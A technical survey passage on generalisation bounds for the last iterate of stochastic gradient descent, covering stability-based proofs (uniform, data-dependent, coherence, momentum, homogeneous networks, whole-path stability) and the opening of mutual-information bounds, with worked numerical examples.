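# Generalisation bounds for the last iterate of SGD from gradient stability along the training path

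## The generalisation gap and the last iterate of SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It starts from a vector of parameters and updates it in many small steps, each using a few training examples. The goal is a model that performs well on examples outside the training set. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse the model can perform on those examples than on the training examples.

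One family of these theorems bounds the generalisation gap using the path SGD takes. The proofs add up how much the gradients change at each step when the data or parameters change slightly. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues proved the family's central theorem in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). They acknowledged that even if their sum measures the right thing, it does not explain why SGD would find paths on which the sum is small.

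### Training loss, test loss and the gap

Let $z$ be one example (say, an image with its label) and $w$ the vector of parameters. A loss function $\ell(w,z)\ge 0$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ does on $z$. The training set $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution. Two averages of the loss matter:

$$L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_Z[\ell(w,Z)].$$

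The first is the training loss. The second is the test loss, also called the population loss: the average over a fresh draw $Z$. Nobody can compute it exactly, since the distribution is unknown, but a held-out test set gives an estimate. Training returns some $W$ that depends on $S$, and the expected generalisation gap is

$$\mathrm{gen}=\mathbb{E}\big[L(W)-L_S(W)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the draw of $S$ and over the algorithm's own randomness. Some authors, among them Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, subtract the other way round. This makes no difference once a theorem bounds the absolute value.

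Taking the expectation weakens the guarantee, though. A bound on $|\mathrm{gen}|$ limits only the average gap over many hypothetical repetitions of the whole experiment, where a large positive gap in one repetition can cancel a negative gap in another.

Estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution is a simple example with one parameter. Suppose the distribution has mean $\mu=2$ and variance $\sigma^2=4$, and the loss is $\ell(w,z)=(w-z)^2$. The test loss at $w$ is then $4+(w-2)^2$. If the training set is 1, 2, 3, 6, the training loss is smallest at the sample mean, 3, where it equals 3.5. The test loss at 3 is 5, so the gap is 1.5. Averaged over all training sets of four numbers, the gap of the sample mean is 2, which matches the exact formula $2\sigma^2/n$ that Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) give for this problem in *Generalization Bounds*.

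### The SGD update

At step $t$, SGD takes a minibatch $B_t$ of $b_t$ training examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\,g(W_t,B_t),\qquad g(w,B)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\nabla_w\ell(w,z).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which scales the step, and $b_t$ is the batch size. The number of passes over the data is $\sum_t b_t/n$. Some implementations pick examples at random at every step, while others shuffle the training set and work through it in order. The sequence $W_1,W_2,\dots,W_T$ is the trajectory, or path, and $W_T$ is the last iterate. (Authors differ by one in where they stop counting, and nothing turns on it.)

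The theorems compare these minibatch gradients with the population gradient $\bar g(w)=\mathbb{E}_Z[\nabla_w\ell(w,Z)]$, the gradient of the test loss. During the first pass over shuffled data, the current parameters $W_t$ do not depend on the examples in the next minibatch, so the minibatch gradient equals the population gradient on average. This no longer holds from the second pass on, because $W_t$ then depends on those examples. This dependence causes much of the difficulty in analysing real training runs, which make many passes.

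In the one-parameter problem with batch size 1, learning rate $1/4$ and starting point 0, each step moves $w$ halfway to the current example. One pass through 1, 2, 3, 6 gives the trajectory 0, 0.5, 1.25, 2.125, 4.0625. The last iterate, 4.0625, is quite a different model from the average of the five iterates, which is about 1.59.

Standard convergence theory covers the average of the iterates, $\frac1T\sum_t W_t$, or a weighted version of it, as Attia, Schliserman and colleagues note in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025). Practitioners usually keep the last iterate. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems*, Vaidyan, Alacaoglu and Friedlander (2026) give this as the reason for the recent interest in the last iterate. They add that averaging can destroy sparsity, the exact zeros that some penalties produce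 in the parameters.

*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports that, with a fixed step size, the last iterate's convergence guarantee is worse than the average's by a factor of $\log T$, although modified step sizes remove the difference. In the experiments in *Convergence Rate of the Last Iterate of Stochastic Proximal Algorithms* (2026), on sparse linear regression and on logistic regression for handwritten digits, the last iterate typically got closer to the optimum than the average did. These results concern how fast SGD lowers its objective on convex problems. For generalisation, the case for studying the last iterate is simpler, since people actually keep that model and a bound for the averaged model does not cover it.

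### A bound on the gap is not a bound on test loss

By definition, expected test loss is expected training loss plus the gap. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, stress that reducing one of these terms generally increases the other, so an algorithm can achieve a small gap by fitting the data badly. The table shows the extent of this trade-off in the one-parameter problem. It gives expected values for $n=4$, with SGD starting from 0 and making one pass.

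| Learning rule | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data and return 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| SGD, learning rate 1/4 | 3.469 | 5.344 | 1.875 |
| SGD, learning rate 1/2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Sample mean | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The rule that ignores the data has zero gap but is useless. At learning rate $1/2$, which Attia and colleagues call the "greedy" step size, each step moves all the way to the current example, so SGD returns the last example. This is a much worse estimate than the sample mean, yet the gap is the same in the last two rows because, for squared loss, it equals $\frac2n\sum_i\mathrm{Cov}(W,Z_i)$. The gap measures how strongly the output depends on the training examples in total, regardless of whether it uses them well.

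Bounding the generalisation gap is still useful for neural networks, because their training loss can be measured directly and is often close to zero, in which case the gap makes up nearly all of the test loss.

### Why counting parameters fails

Older bounds hold for every parameter vector at once, whatever algorithm chose it. For two-class problems the standard measure is the VC dimension, $d_{VC}$: the size of the largest set of inputs that the models in a class can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $w$ in the class satisfies

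$$|L(w)-L_S(w)|\le\sqrt{c\,\frac{d_{VC}+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $c$, when the loss is the classification error. This is useful when $n$ is much larger than $d_{VC}$. But a two-layer network with only $2n+k$ weights can produce any labels whatever on $n$ inputs of dimension $k$, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). For networks of that size $d_{VC}$ is at least $n$, and the right-hand side stops shrinking however much data arrives. One of the image classifiers in their experiments had 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training images, and such networks do fit even random labels in practice. A class that contains memorisers gets a vacuous bound, and the bound is just as vacuous for those of its members that generalise well.

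So researchers turned to the parameter vectors that training reaches. Hardt and colleagues bounded the generalisation gap of SGD using the algorithm's sensitivity to single training examples, without counting parameters. Zhang and colleagues objected that worst-case sensitivity over all datasets depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same for true and random labels, even though the gaps differ enormously. A bound that distinguishes the two cases has to depend on the data, and one possible source of that dependence is the gradients that SGD computes along its path.

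### Terms that the theorems use

Four of the terms describe the shape of the loss as a function of the parameters:

- A loss is $C$-Lipschitz if moving the parameters changes it by at most $C$ times the distance moved: $|\ell(u,z)-\ell(v,z)|\le C\|u-v\|$.
- It is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved: $\|\nabla\ell(u,z)-\nabla\ell(v,z)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|$.
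- It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents: $\ell(u,z)\ge\ell(v,z)+\langle\nabla\ell(v,z),u-v\rangle$.
- The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the loss curves in each direction: $H_{jk}=\partial^2\ell/\partial w_j\partial w_k$.

The other three come from probability and information theory:

- A loss is $R$-subgaussian if, over random examples, it strays from its mean no more readily than a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$ does: $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(\ell(w,Z)-\mathbb{E}\ell(w,Z))}\le e^{\lambda^2R^2/2}$ for all $\lambda$.
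- Relative entropy measures how easily samples from a distribution $P$ give themselves away as not coming from $Q$: $D(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_P[\log(dP/dQ)]$.
- Mutual information measures how much the returned parameters reveal about the training set, as the relative entropy between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent: $I(W;S)=D(P_{W,S}\|P_W\otimes P_S)$.

In the one-parameter problem the Hessian is 2 everywhere, so the loss is convex and 2-smooth. The loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its gradient $2(w-z)$ is unbounded, and with Gaussian data it is not subgaussian either. Even the simplest regression problem can therefore fall outside a theorem's assumptions. The subgaussian condition is easier to meet, since any loss bounded between $a$ and $b$ is $(b-a)/2$-subgaussian. As Neu and colleagues point out, a Lipschitz constant is harder to guarantee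 for a deep network. Its loss is also not convex in its parameters.

### Changing one example, or adding noise

The proofs get at the gap through two kinds of perturbation. One is to swap a single training example for another and retrain. If the swap hardly changes the model, then the model does about as well on an example it trained on as on one it never saw, and the gap must be small. Hardt and colleagues call an algorithm $A$ uniformly stable with constant $\epsilon$ if, for all training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

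$$\sup_z\ \mathbb{E}_A\big[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big]\le\epsilon,$$

and $|\mathrm{gen}|\le\epsilon$ follows. This is the strictest form of replace-one stability.

The sensitivity of the last iterate to a change in one example depends on the learning rate and on when that example appears. In the training set 1, 2, 3, 6, replacing the 6 with a 2 moves the sample mean from 3 to 2. It moves the last iterate of SGD at learning rate $1/4$ twice as far, from 4.0625 to 2.0625, because the 6 came last. Changing the first example from 1 to 5, a change of the same size, moves the last iterate by only 0.25, since each later step halves the effect. At learning rate $1/2$, replacing the final 6 with a 2 moves the last iterate by the full 4, and changing any earlier example has no effect.

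Turning this into a guarantee requires a worst-case bound. Suppose all the numbers lie between 0 and 10. A swap then moves the sample mean by at most $10/n$, and the gradient is never larger than 20, so the loss on any example changes by at most $200/n$. For $n=4$, the resulting bound on the gap is 50, while the actual gap is 2 if the variance is still 4. The bound shrinks at the right rate, $1/n$, but it is loose because it combines the worst swap with the worst test example.

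The other perturbation adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the parameters and keeps the data fixed. With noise of variance $s^2=0.25$ around $w=3$, the expected training loss rises from 3.5 to 3.75 and the expected test loss from 5 to 5.25. In general, small noise of variance $s^2$ in each coordinate raises the expected loss by about $\frac{s^2}{2}$ times the sum of the diagonal entries of the loss's Hessian, so the rise is small where the loss is flat. In this example, the noise also shifts the population gradient $2(w-2)$ by $2\xi$. The expected squared shift, $4s^2=1$, is the gradient sensitivity at $w=3$.

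Noise is relevant to generalisation because it hides information about the training data. The sample mean is a deterministic function of the training set and takes a continuum of values, so the mutual information between them is infinite, as *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) points out, even though the true gap is tiny for large $n$. Adding the noise reduces the mutual information to $\frac12\log\big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{ns^2}\big)$, which is about 0.80 here. Xu and Raginsky had shown that low mutual information implies a small gap, and Neu and colleagues applied this result to SGD by adding noise in the proof but not in training.

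Relative entropy connects the two perturbations, the swapped data point and the added noise. Swapping the 6 for a 2 moves the sample mean from 3 to 2, and without noise anyone who sees the output can tell which training set produced it. With noise of variance $s^2$ on both outputs, the relative entropy between them is $(3-2)^2/(2s^2)$, which is 2 for $s^2=0.25$ and 0.5 for $s^2=1$. The larger noise hides the swap better, but it adds 1 to the loss instead of 0.25. In this problem the increase is the same on training and test data, so it cancels out of the generalisation gap. A neural network's training and test losses can curve differently around the last iterate, so noise can increase them by different amounts, and the bound needs a separate flatness term to account for the difference.

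## Proofs that change one training example

The generalisation gap equals an average over swaps. Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that training returns, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set $S$ with a fresh draw $Z_i'$ in place of $Z_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{gen}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

Training on $S^{(i)}$ does not use $Z_i$, so the resulting model's expected loss on $Z_i$ equals the expected test loss. The losses $\ell(A(S),Z_i)$ average to the training loss. The expected gap between test and training loss is therefore the average increase in loss on a training example when that example is replaced before training. For a Lipschitz loss, we can bound this gap by bounding how far replacing one example moves the last iterate.

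### Two runs that differ in one example

In the proof, Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of SGD from the same starting point, on datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. Both runs visit the examples in the same order, one per step. Let $D_t=\|W_t-W_t'\|$ be the distance between their weights at step $t$, which starts at 0.

At most steps, both runs use the same example $z$. The distance can still change, because the runs compute the gradient of $\ell(\cdot,z)$ at different points. If the loss is $\beta$-smooth, the two gradients differ by at most $\beta D_t$, so

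$$D_{t+1}\le(1+\eta_t\beta)D_t.$$

Convexity improves this. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two current points and $\Delta$ the difference between their gradients. For a convex, $\beta$-smooth loss, $\langle u-v,\Delta\rangle\ge\|\Delta\|^2/\beta$, so

$$\|u-v-\eta_t\Delta\|^2=\|u-v\|^2-2\eta_t\langle u-v,\Delta\rangle+\eta_t^2\|\Delta\|^2\le\|u-v\|^2-\eta_t\Big(\frac2\beta-\eta_t\Big)\|\Delta\|^2.$$

As long as $\eta_t\le2/\beta$, the distance does not grow.

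With probability $1/n$, the step uses the example in which the datasets differ. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but neither is longer than the Lipschitz constant $C$, so the step adds at most $2\eta_tC$ to the distance. In the convex case this is the only source of growth, and the expected distance rises by at most $2\eta_tC/n$ per step. Adding up the steps and multiplying by $C$ to turn distance into loss gives

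$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{2C^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

This argument applies directly to the last iterate. With a constant learning rate, averaging the iterates only halves the bound, because replacing a training example doesn't change the iterates computed before SGD first uses that example.

In the one-parameter problem with numbers between 0 and 10, $C=20$ and $\beta=2$. One pass over four examples at learning rate $1/4$ gives a bound of 200, although the loss never exceeds 100. At this learning rate the bound stays at 200 for every $n$, because a pass over $n$ examples takes $n$ steps. With the smaller learning rate $\eta_t=1/\sqrt n$, the bound is $800/\sqrt n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

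The true gap falls like $1/n$ even at the constant learning rate, because in this problem each step on a shared example halves the distance between the two runs. Hardt and colleagues have a separate theorem for losses like this one that are strongly convex, meaning their curvature is at least some $\gamma>0$ everywhere. It bounds the gap by $2C^2/(\gamma n)$, here $400/n$, however long training lasts.

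### The expansion factor in nonconvex training

Without convexity, every shared step can stretch the distance. Unrolling the recursion gives, up to a negligible correction,

$$\mathbb{E}[D_T]\le\frac{2C}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t\prod_{k=t+1}^T(1+\eta_k\beta),$$

and the product can be as large as about $\exp(\beta\sum_k\eta_k)$.

Kuzborskij and Lampert trained a small convolutional network with 18,000 parameters on MNIST images of handwritten digits (*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). The largest gradient norm along the training path was about 79, and the largest Hessian norm was about 1,692. These are lower estimates of $C$ and $\beta$, since the norms may be larger off the path. With this estimate of $\beta$ and a constant learning rate of 0.001, the factor is 2.69 per step, which compounds to about $10^{43}$ after 100 steps.

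Hardt and colleagues keep the product under control with step sizes $\eta_t\le c/t$. The sum of the step sizes then grows only like $c\log T$, and the product like $T^{\beta c}$. They also use the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it meets the swapped example. The chance of meeting it within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, and until then the two runs are identical. For a loss between 0 and 1, splitting training at $t_0$ gives

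$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{t_0}{n}+\frac{2C^2}{\beta(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{\beta c}.$$

By the time the runs separate, the steps are already small. The best choice of $t_0$ gives approximately

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{1+1/(\beta c)}{n-1}\,(2cC^2)^{\frac{1}{\beta c+1}}\,T^{\frac{\beta c}{\beta c+1}}.$$

With the MNIST constants, 60,000 examples and $c=1/\beta\approx0.0006$, this formula gives a bound of 0.02 after one pass. But the step sizes in that pass add up to only 0.007, the same as seven steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Raising $c$ to 0.01 makes that total about 17 times as large, and the bound becomes 0.75 after one pass and 1.44 after two. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous after two passes.

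People rarely train with $1/t$ steps. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network trained faster and was more accurate with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ than with $1/t$ steps.

The recursion suggests why some common training practices could help. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, replaces $\beta$ with $\beta$ minus the decay rate, though a decay rate of 0.0005 hardly changes a $\beta$ of 1,692. Gradient clipping caps $C$, and dropout, which zeroes random parts of the gradient, reduces $C$.

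### Replacing worst-case constants with quantities from training

Zhang and colleagues' objection to worst-case stability applies here because $C$ and $\beta$ are maxima over all possible examples. Two groups responded by averaging over the data distribution instead of assuming the worst dataset.

Kuzborskij and Lampert made the bound depend on where training starts. In the convex case their idea is that SGD cannot take large gradient steps forever, because the test loss has only so far to fall. A step against the population gradient $\bar g(W_t)$ lowers the test loss by roughly $\eta_t\|\bar g(W_t)\|^2$, so, ignoring gradient noise, these terms add up to at most about $L(W_1)-L^\star$, where $L^\star$ is the lowest achievable test loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

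$$\sum_t\eta_t\|\bar g(W_t)\|\lesssim\sqrt{\Big(\sum_t\eta_t\Big)\big(L(W_1)-L^\star\big)}.$$

With steps $\eta_t=c/\sqrt t$, and with $\sigma^2$ bounding the variance of the single-example gradients, the bound on the gap has order

$$\sqrt{c\,(L(W_1)-L^\star)}\;\frac{T^{1/4}}{n}+c\,\sigma\,\frac{\sqrt T}{n}.$$

A good starting point shrinks the left-hand term. If the gradients are noisy, the other term dominates and grows with $T$ as fast as Hardt and colleagues' bound. The proof requires a fresh example at every step, so it applies only to a single pass over the data.

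Their nonconvex theorem has the same form as the bound for $c/t$ steps, but it replaces the number of steps $T$ with $T$ times the expected test loss of the returned model, and $\beta$ with a smaller constant that depends mainly on the average curvature at the starting point. Intuitively, such small steps keep SGD near its start, so the curvature there matters more than the worst curvature anywhere. The theorem also assumes that the Hessian changes at a limited rate.

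On the MNIST network, the new formula gave a value about ten times smaller than the old one, and smaller still when training started from partly trained weights. These values are not guarantees, because Kuzborskij and Lampert used $c=0.001$, while their theorem requires both $c\le1/\beta\approx0.0006$ and $c\le1/(4(2\beta\ln T)^2)$, which is about $5\times10^{-10}$ for 1,000 steps.

Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the Lipschitz constant altogether. They measure stability by the average squared distance

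$$\epsilon^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\|^2,$$

which they call on-average model stability. Their main tool is that a nonnegative $\beta$-smooth loss cannot be steep where it is low. If it were, one gradient step would take it below zero. In symbols, $\|\nabla\ell(w,z)\|^2\le2\beta\,\ell(w,z)$.

Applied to the swap identity at the top of the section, this gives

$$\mathrm{gen}\le\epsilon\sqrt{2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(W_T)]}+\frac{\beta}{2}\epsilon^2.$$

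The training loss now does part of the work that $C$ did before. If it is zero, only the term in $\epsilon^2$ remains. The same inequality limits how far a step on the swapped example can push the two runs apart. For convex losses and $\eta_t\le2/\beta$, Lei and Ying obtain

$$\epsilon^2\le\frac{8e\beta(1+T/n)}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t^2\,\mathbb{E}[L_S(W_t)].$$

Fast training therefore tightens the bound, an effect that a worst-case constant does not capture. At a constant learning rate, the training losses over 10,000 steps add up to about 9.8 if the loss falls like $1/t$, compared with 10,000 if it stays at 1. The bound also applies to the one-parameter problem with Gaussian data, where $C$ is infinite and Hardt and colleagues' theorem gives no finite bound.

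The stability bound is for the last iterate. To bound the test loss, Lei and Ying switch to a weighted average of the iterates, because they combine stability with a convergence result for averages.

Deep networks lose most of this advantage because, without convexity, the squared distance can again grow by a factor of $(1+\eta_t\beta)^2$ at each step. Lei and Ying found a useful intermediate case, in which the loss on a single example may be nonconvex but the training loss is convex. The inner product in the squared distance is then nonnegative when averaged over the choice of example, so a shared step multiplies the expected squared distance by at most $1+\eta_t^2\beta^2$. With step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the product of these factors over $T$ steps stays bounded. The result shows that nonconvexity in individual losses need not cause exponential growth, but it still requires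 the Lipschitz assumption, and a deep network's training loss is not convex.

### The coherence theorem

The recursion has another wasteful step. When the runs meet the swapped example, Hardt and colleagues allow for two gradients of length $C$ in opposite directions. If all examples have similar gradients, swapping one for another hardly matters. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, build this into the proof. They define the coherence of the gradients at $w$ as

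$$\alpha(w)=\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_Z\nabla\ell(w,Z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_Z\|\nabla\ell(w,Z)\|^2}.$$

Coherence is 1 when every example has the same nonzero gradient and 0 when the gradients cancel. It is $1/m$ when the gradients of $m$ examples are mutually orthogonal and equal in length.

To bring coherence into the recursion, they split the difference between the two gradients in the swap step. One part compares both examples at the same parameters, and the other comes from the distance between the runs and joins the usual expansion factor. For independent examples $Z$ and $Z'$,

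$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(w,Z)-\nabla\ell(w,Z')\|^2=2\big(1-\alpha(w)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\ell(w,Z)\|^2\le2\big(1-\alpha(w)\big)C^2.$$

A minibatch of size $b$ contains the swapped example with probability $b/n$ and gives it weight $1/b$, so the batch size cancels. The theorem, for a loss that is $C$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth, is

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\frac{C^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\left[\prod_{k=t+1}^T(1+\eta_k\beta)\right]\eta_t\sqrt{2\big(1-\alpha(W_{t-1})\big)}.$$

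Chatterjee and Zielinski number the starting point 0, so step $t$ computes its gradient at $W_{t-1}$. Each step adds an incoherence penalty, multiplied by its step size and by all the expansion that later steps can cause.

Because of that product, early incoherence adds more to the bound than late incoherence. If $\eta_k\beta=0.1$ throughout 100 steps, incoherence at the first step counts about 12,500 times as much as the same incoherence at the last, because the 99 later steps may each stretch the resulting distance by 10 per cent. In the one-parameter problem, the later steps shrink that distance. The heavy weight on early steps comes from assuming that every later step stretches the distance as much as possible, so the theorem does not establish that early coherence matters more in practice.

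The penalty varies little unless coherence is near 1. It falls only from 1.41 at $\alpha=0$ to 1 at $\alpha=0.5$, and Chatterjee and Zielinski acknowledge that coherence in real networks is far below 0.5. They call the bound extremely loose and useful only qualitatively.

There is also a gap in the proof. It treats the original example $Z_i$ as a fresh draw, independent of the current parameters. This is true only until SGD first uses $Z_i$. After that the parameters depend on it, and its gradient may be much smaller than that of a new example. With $g_i$ for the gradient on training example $i$ and $g_Z$ for the gradient on a new example, the average squared difference at parameters $w$ is then

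$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i\|^2+\mathbb{E}_Z\|g_Z\|^2-2\big\langle\nabla L_S(w),\nabla L(w)\big\rangle,$$

and population coherence alone does not determine this expression. Chatterjee and Zielinski present their theorem as free of Kuzborskij and Lampert's restriction to one pass, but the proof as written does not support coherence penalties on later passes. Networks generally memorise random labels over many passes, so the missing case is an important one.

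### A "real" and a "random" dataset with six features

The idea behind the theorem is easier to see in Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy example. They fit a linear model $w\cdot x$ with six weights to four training examples, using full-batch gradient descent on the loss $\frac12(y-w\cdot x)^2$, starting with all weights at zero. They test the model on a fifth example.

In the "real" dataset, the first example is $x=(1,0,0,0,0,1)$ with $y=1$, and the second is $x=(0,-1,0,0,0,-1)$ with $y=-1$. The others follow the same pattern. Each example has a feature of its own, and all share the sixth, which always matches the label. The "random" dataset is the same except that the sixth feature is always 0, so the training examples have nothing in common with the test example.

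By symmetry, all four training examples have the same error $r$ at every step. In the real dataset, the descent direction averaged over the examples is

$$r\cdot\Big(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,0,1\Big).$$

The shared weight therefore grows four times as fast as each private weight. Training stops when a private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, with the private weight at 0.2 and the shared weight at 0.8. In the random dataset, each private weight has to reach 1 on its own.

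| | "Real" | "Random" |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the training gradients | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Final weight on each training example's own feature | 0.2 | 1 |
| Final weight on the shared feature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Final training loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on the fifth example | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Distance the solution moves if the fifth example replaces the fourth | 0.28 | 1.41 |

The memorising solution $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$ would also fit the real training set perfectly, but with a test loss of 0.5. Gradient descent reaches a better solution because the examples reinforce one another in the shared direction, which also makes the solution less sensitive to swapping one example. In this case, greater coherence goes with greater stability and a smaller gap, as the theory suggests.

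The theorem's formula also separates the two datasets, but almost entirely through training time. Suppose training takes very small steps and stops when the error has fallen to a tenth of its initial value. The random data then takes five times as long to fit, and the expansion factor compounds throughout. Using the training-set coherence and taking $C$ to be the largest gradient on the path, the formula gives about 8.4 for the real data and 3,060 for the random data, while the actual gaps are 0.03 and 0.50. Setting the coherence to zero in both cases raises the formula's values only to 13.7 and 3,540, so the explicit penalty adds little. Coherence matters mostly because it speeds up training.

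### Momentum

Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, extend on-average model stability to SGD with momentum, which moves along a decaying sum of past gradients:

$$M_t=\kappa M_{t-1}+g(W_t,B_t),\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta M_t,\qquad0\le\kappa<1.$$

Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. In the new theorem, for a fixed $\eta$, momentum worsens the bound on the distance between the runs by at most a factor of order $(1-\kappa)^{-3/2}$, which is about 32 at the common setting $\kappa=0.9$.

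This comparison is somewhat unfair to momentum because each gradient eventually moves the parameters by $\eta/(1-\kappa)$ times its length. At $\kappa=0.9$, the steps are effectively ten times as large. Reducing $\eta$ to compensate lowers the extra factor in the same bound to order $(1-\kappa)^{-1/2}$.

The theorem assumes that the loss is nonnegative, convex and smooth, but not that it is Lipschitz. Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions, but deep networks do not because their loss is not convex. The learning rate must also be small, at most $0.0025/\beta$ for $\kappa=0.9$. As in Lei and Ying's work, the stability bound applies to the last iterate, while the test-loss bound applies to the average of the iterates.

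### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues' 2026 theorem covers a class of nonconvex networks and allows steps larger than $1/t$. A network $\Phi$ is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $a>0$ multiplies its output by $a^H$. For example, a network with three ReLU layers and no bias terms has $H=3$. Rescaling the weights does not change the sign of the output, so in two-class problems the prediction depends only on the direction $V_t=W_t/\|W_t\|$. Ma and colleagues measure the gap at $V_t$.

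A step of size $\eta_t$ changes the direction as if SGD had taken an effective step of size

$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta_t\|W_t\|^{H-2}$$

on the unit sphere. With the loss $\max\{0,-y\,\Phi(w;x)\}$, training keeps shrinking the weights as long as some examples remain misclassified. For $H=3$, the norm can fall like $1/\sqrt t$, so real steps of order $1/\sqrt t$ amount to effective steps of order $1/t$. The recursion of Hardt and colleagues then works on the sphere, where expansion is polynomial in $T$.

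The architecture is realistic enough. ReLU networks are not smooth, but the theorem needs only gradients close to those of a smooth function, and deeper networks fit the definition if their layers are normalised. The assumption about the training loss is harder to meet. At every step, the loss on the sphere must be at least half the lowest achievable test loss, which must be positive. A network that fits noisy labels perfectly, a behaviour Zhang and colleagues made famous, violates this assumption. Ma and colleagues explain that they need it because if the training loss falls below half the lowest achievable test loss, the generalisation gap is at least the other half, so no theorem could show that it vanishes.

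The bound also allows little reuse of the data. When the loss is smooth, it is of order $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$ for $T$ steps and $n$ examples, where $m$ grows with the curvature and the largest loss. In one of the paper's worked examples, $m$ is at least 34, so the bound shrinks with $n$ only if $T$ grows more slowly than about $n^{1.03}$. For 50,000 examples, $n^{1.03}$ steps is about 1.4 passes over the data.

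Ma and colleagues also list earlier theorems that allow constant step sizes in nonconvex training. These theorems assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed positive multiple of the gap between the training loss and its minimum. The condition rules out poor local minima and flat regions away from the optimum, and Ma and colleagues consider it too close to convexity to explain ordinary training.

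### Stability of the whole path

All these theorems fix in advance which iterate to return. In practice people often choose when to stop by looking at the run. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, therefore bound the largest gap anywhere on the path,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\le T}\big(L(W_t)-L_S(W_t)\big)\Big],$$

which covers the last iterate along with every other stopping point. Their condition, random set stability, concerns the whole set of iterates. After a swap, any iterate selected from the old path must have a counterpart on the new path with nearly the same loss on every example, on average over SGD's randomness. The final bound multiplies the cube root of the stability constant by a measure of the path's geometric complexity.

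For a Lipschitz loss, the constant comes from adding up the replace-one stability of all the iterates, which makes it easy to verify but large. With a convex, smooth loss and a constant step size, the $t$-th iterate has stability of order $t/n$, so the sum over $T$ steps has order $T^2/n$. This sum shrinks with more data only if $T$ is well below $\sqrt n$, which is about 224 for 50,000 examples. For nonconvex losses, the analysis uses projected SGD, which keeps the parameters inside a ball, with step sizes of at most $c/t$. Even then the sum grows faster than $T/n$, so this approach gives no guarantee for a full pass over the data.

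Adding up the iterates one by one may be very wasteful, since neighbouring points on a path tend to move together after one training example is swapped. Tuci and colleagues also estimated the stability constant numerically and found that it decreased as the training set grew.

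## Proofs that add noise to the parameters only in the analysis

The proofs in the previous section followed one swapped example through training. Mutual information covers the whole training set at once. Xu and Raginsky proved that if the loss is $R$-subgaussian at every $w$, then

$$|\mathrm{gen}|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\,I(W;S)}.$$

They built on a result by Russo and Zou, who had covered only finite sets of models.

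The proof is short. Let $\bar W$ have the same distribution as $W$ but be independent of $S$. For any function $h$, a standard inequality for relative entropy gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h(W,S)]\le I(W;S)+\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{h(\bar W,S)}\big].$$

Let $h(w,S)=\lambda\,(L(w)-L_S(w))$. Because $\bar W$ is independent of $S$, its training loss is an average of $n$ independent losses with mean $L(\bar W)$, so the logarithm is at most $\lambda^2R^2/(2n)$. Hence $\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}\le I(W;S)+\lambda^2R^2/(2n)$, and $\lambda=\sqrt{2nI(W;S)}/R$ gives the bound. A negative $\lambda$ gives the same bound on $-\mathrm{gen}$.

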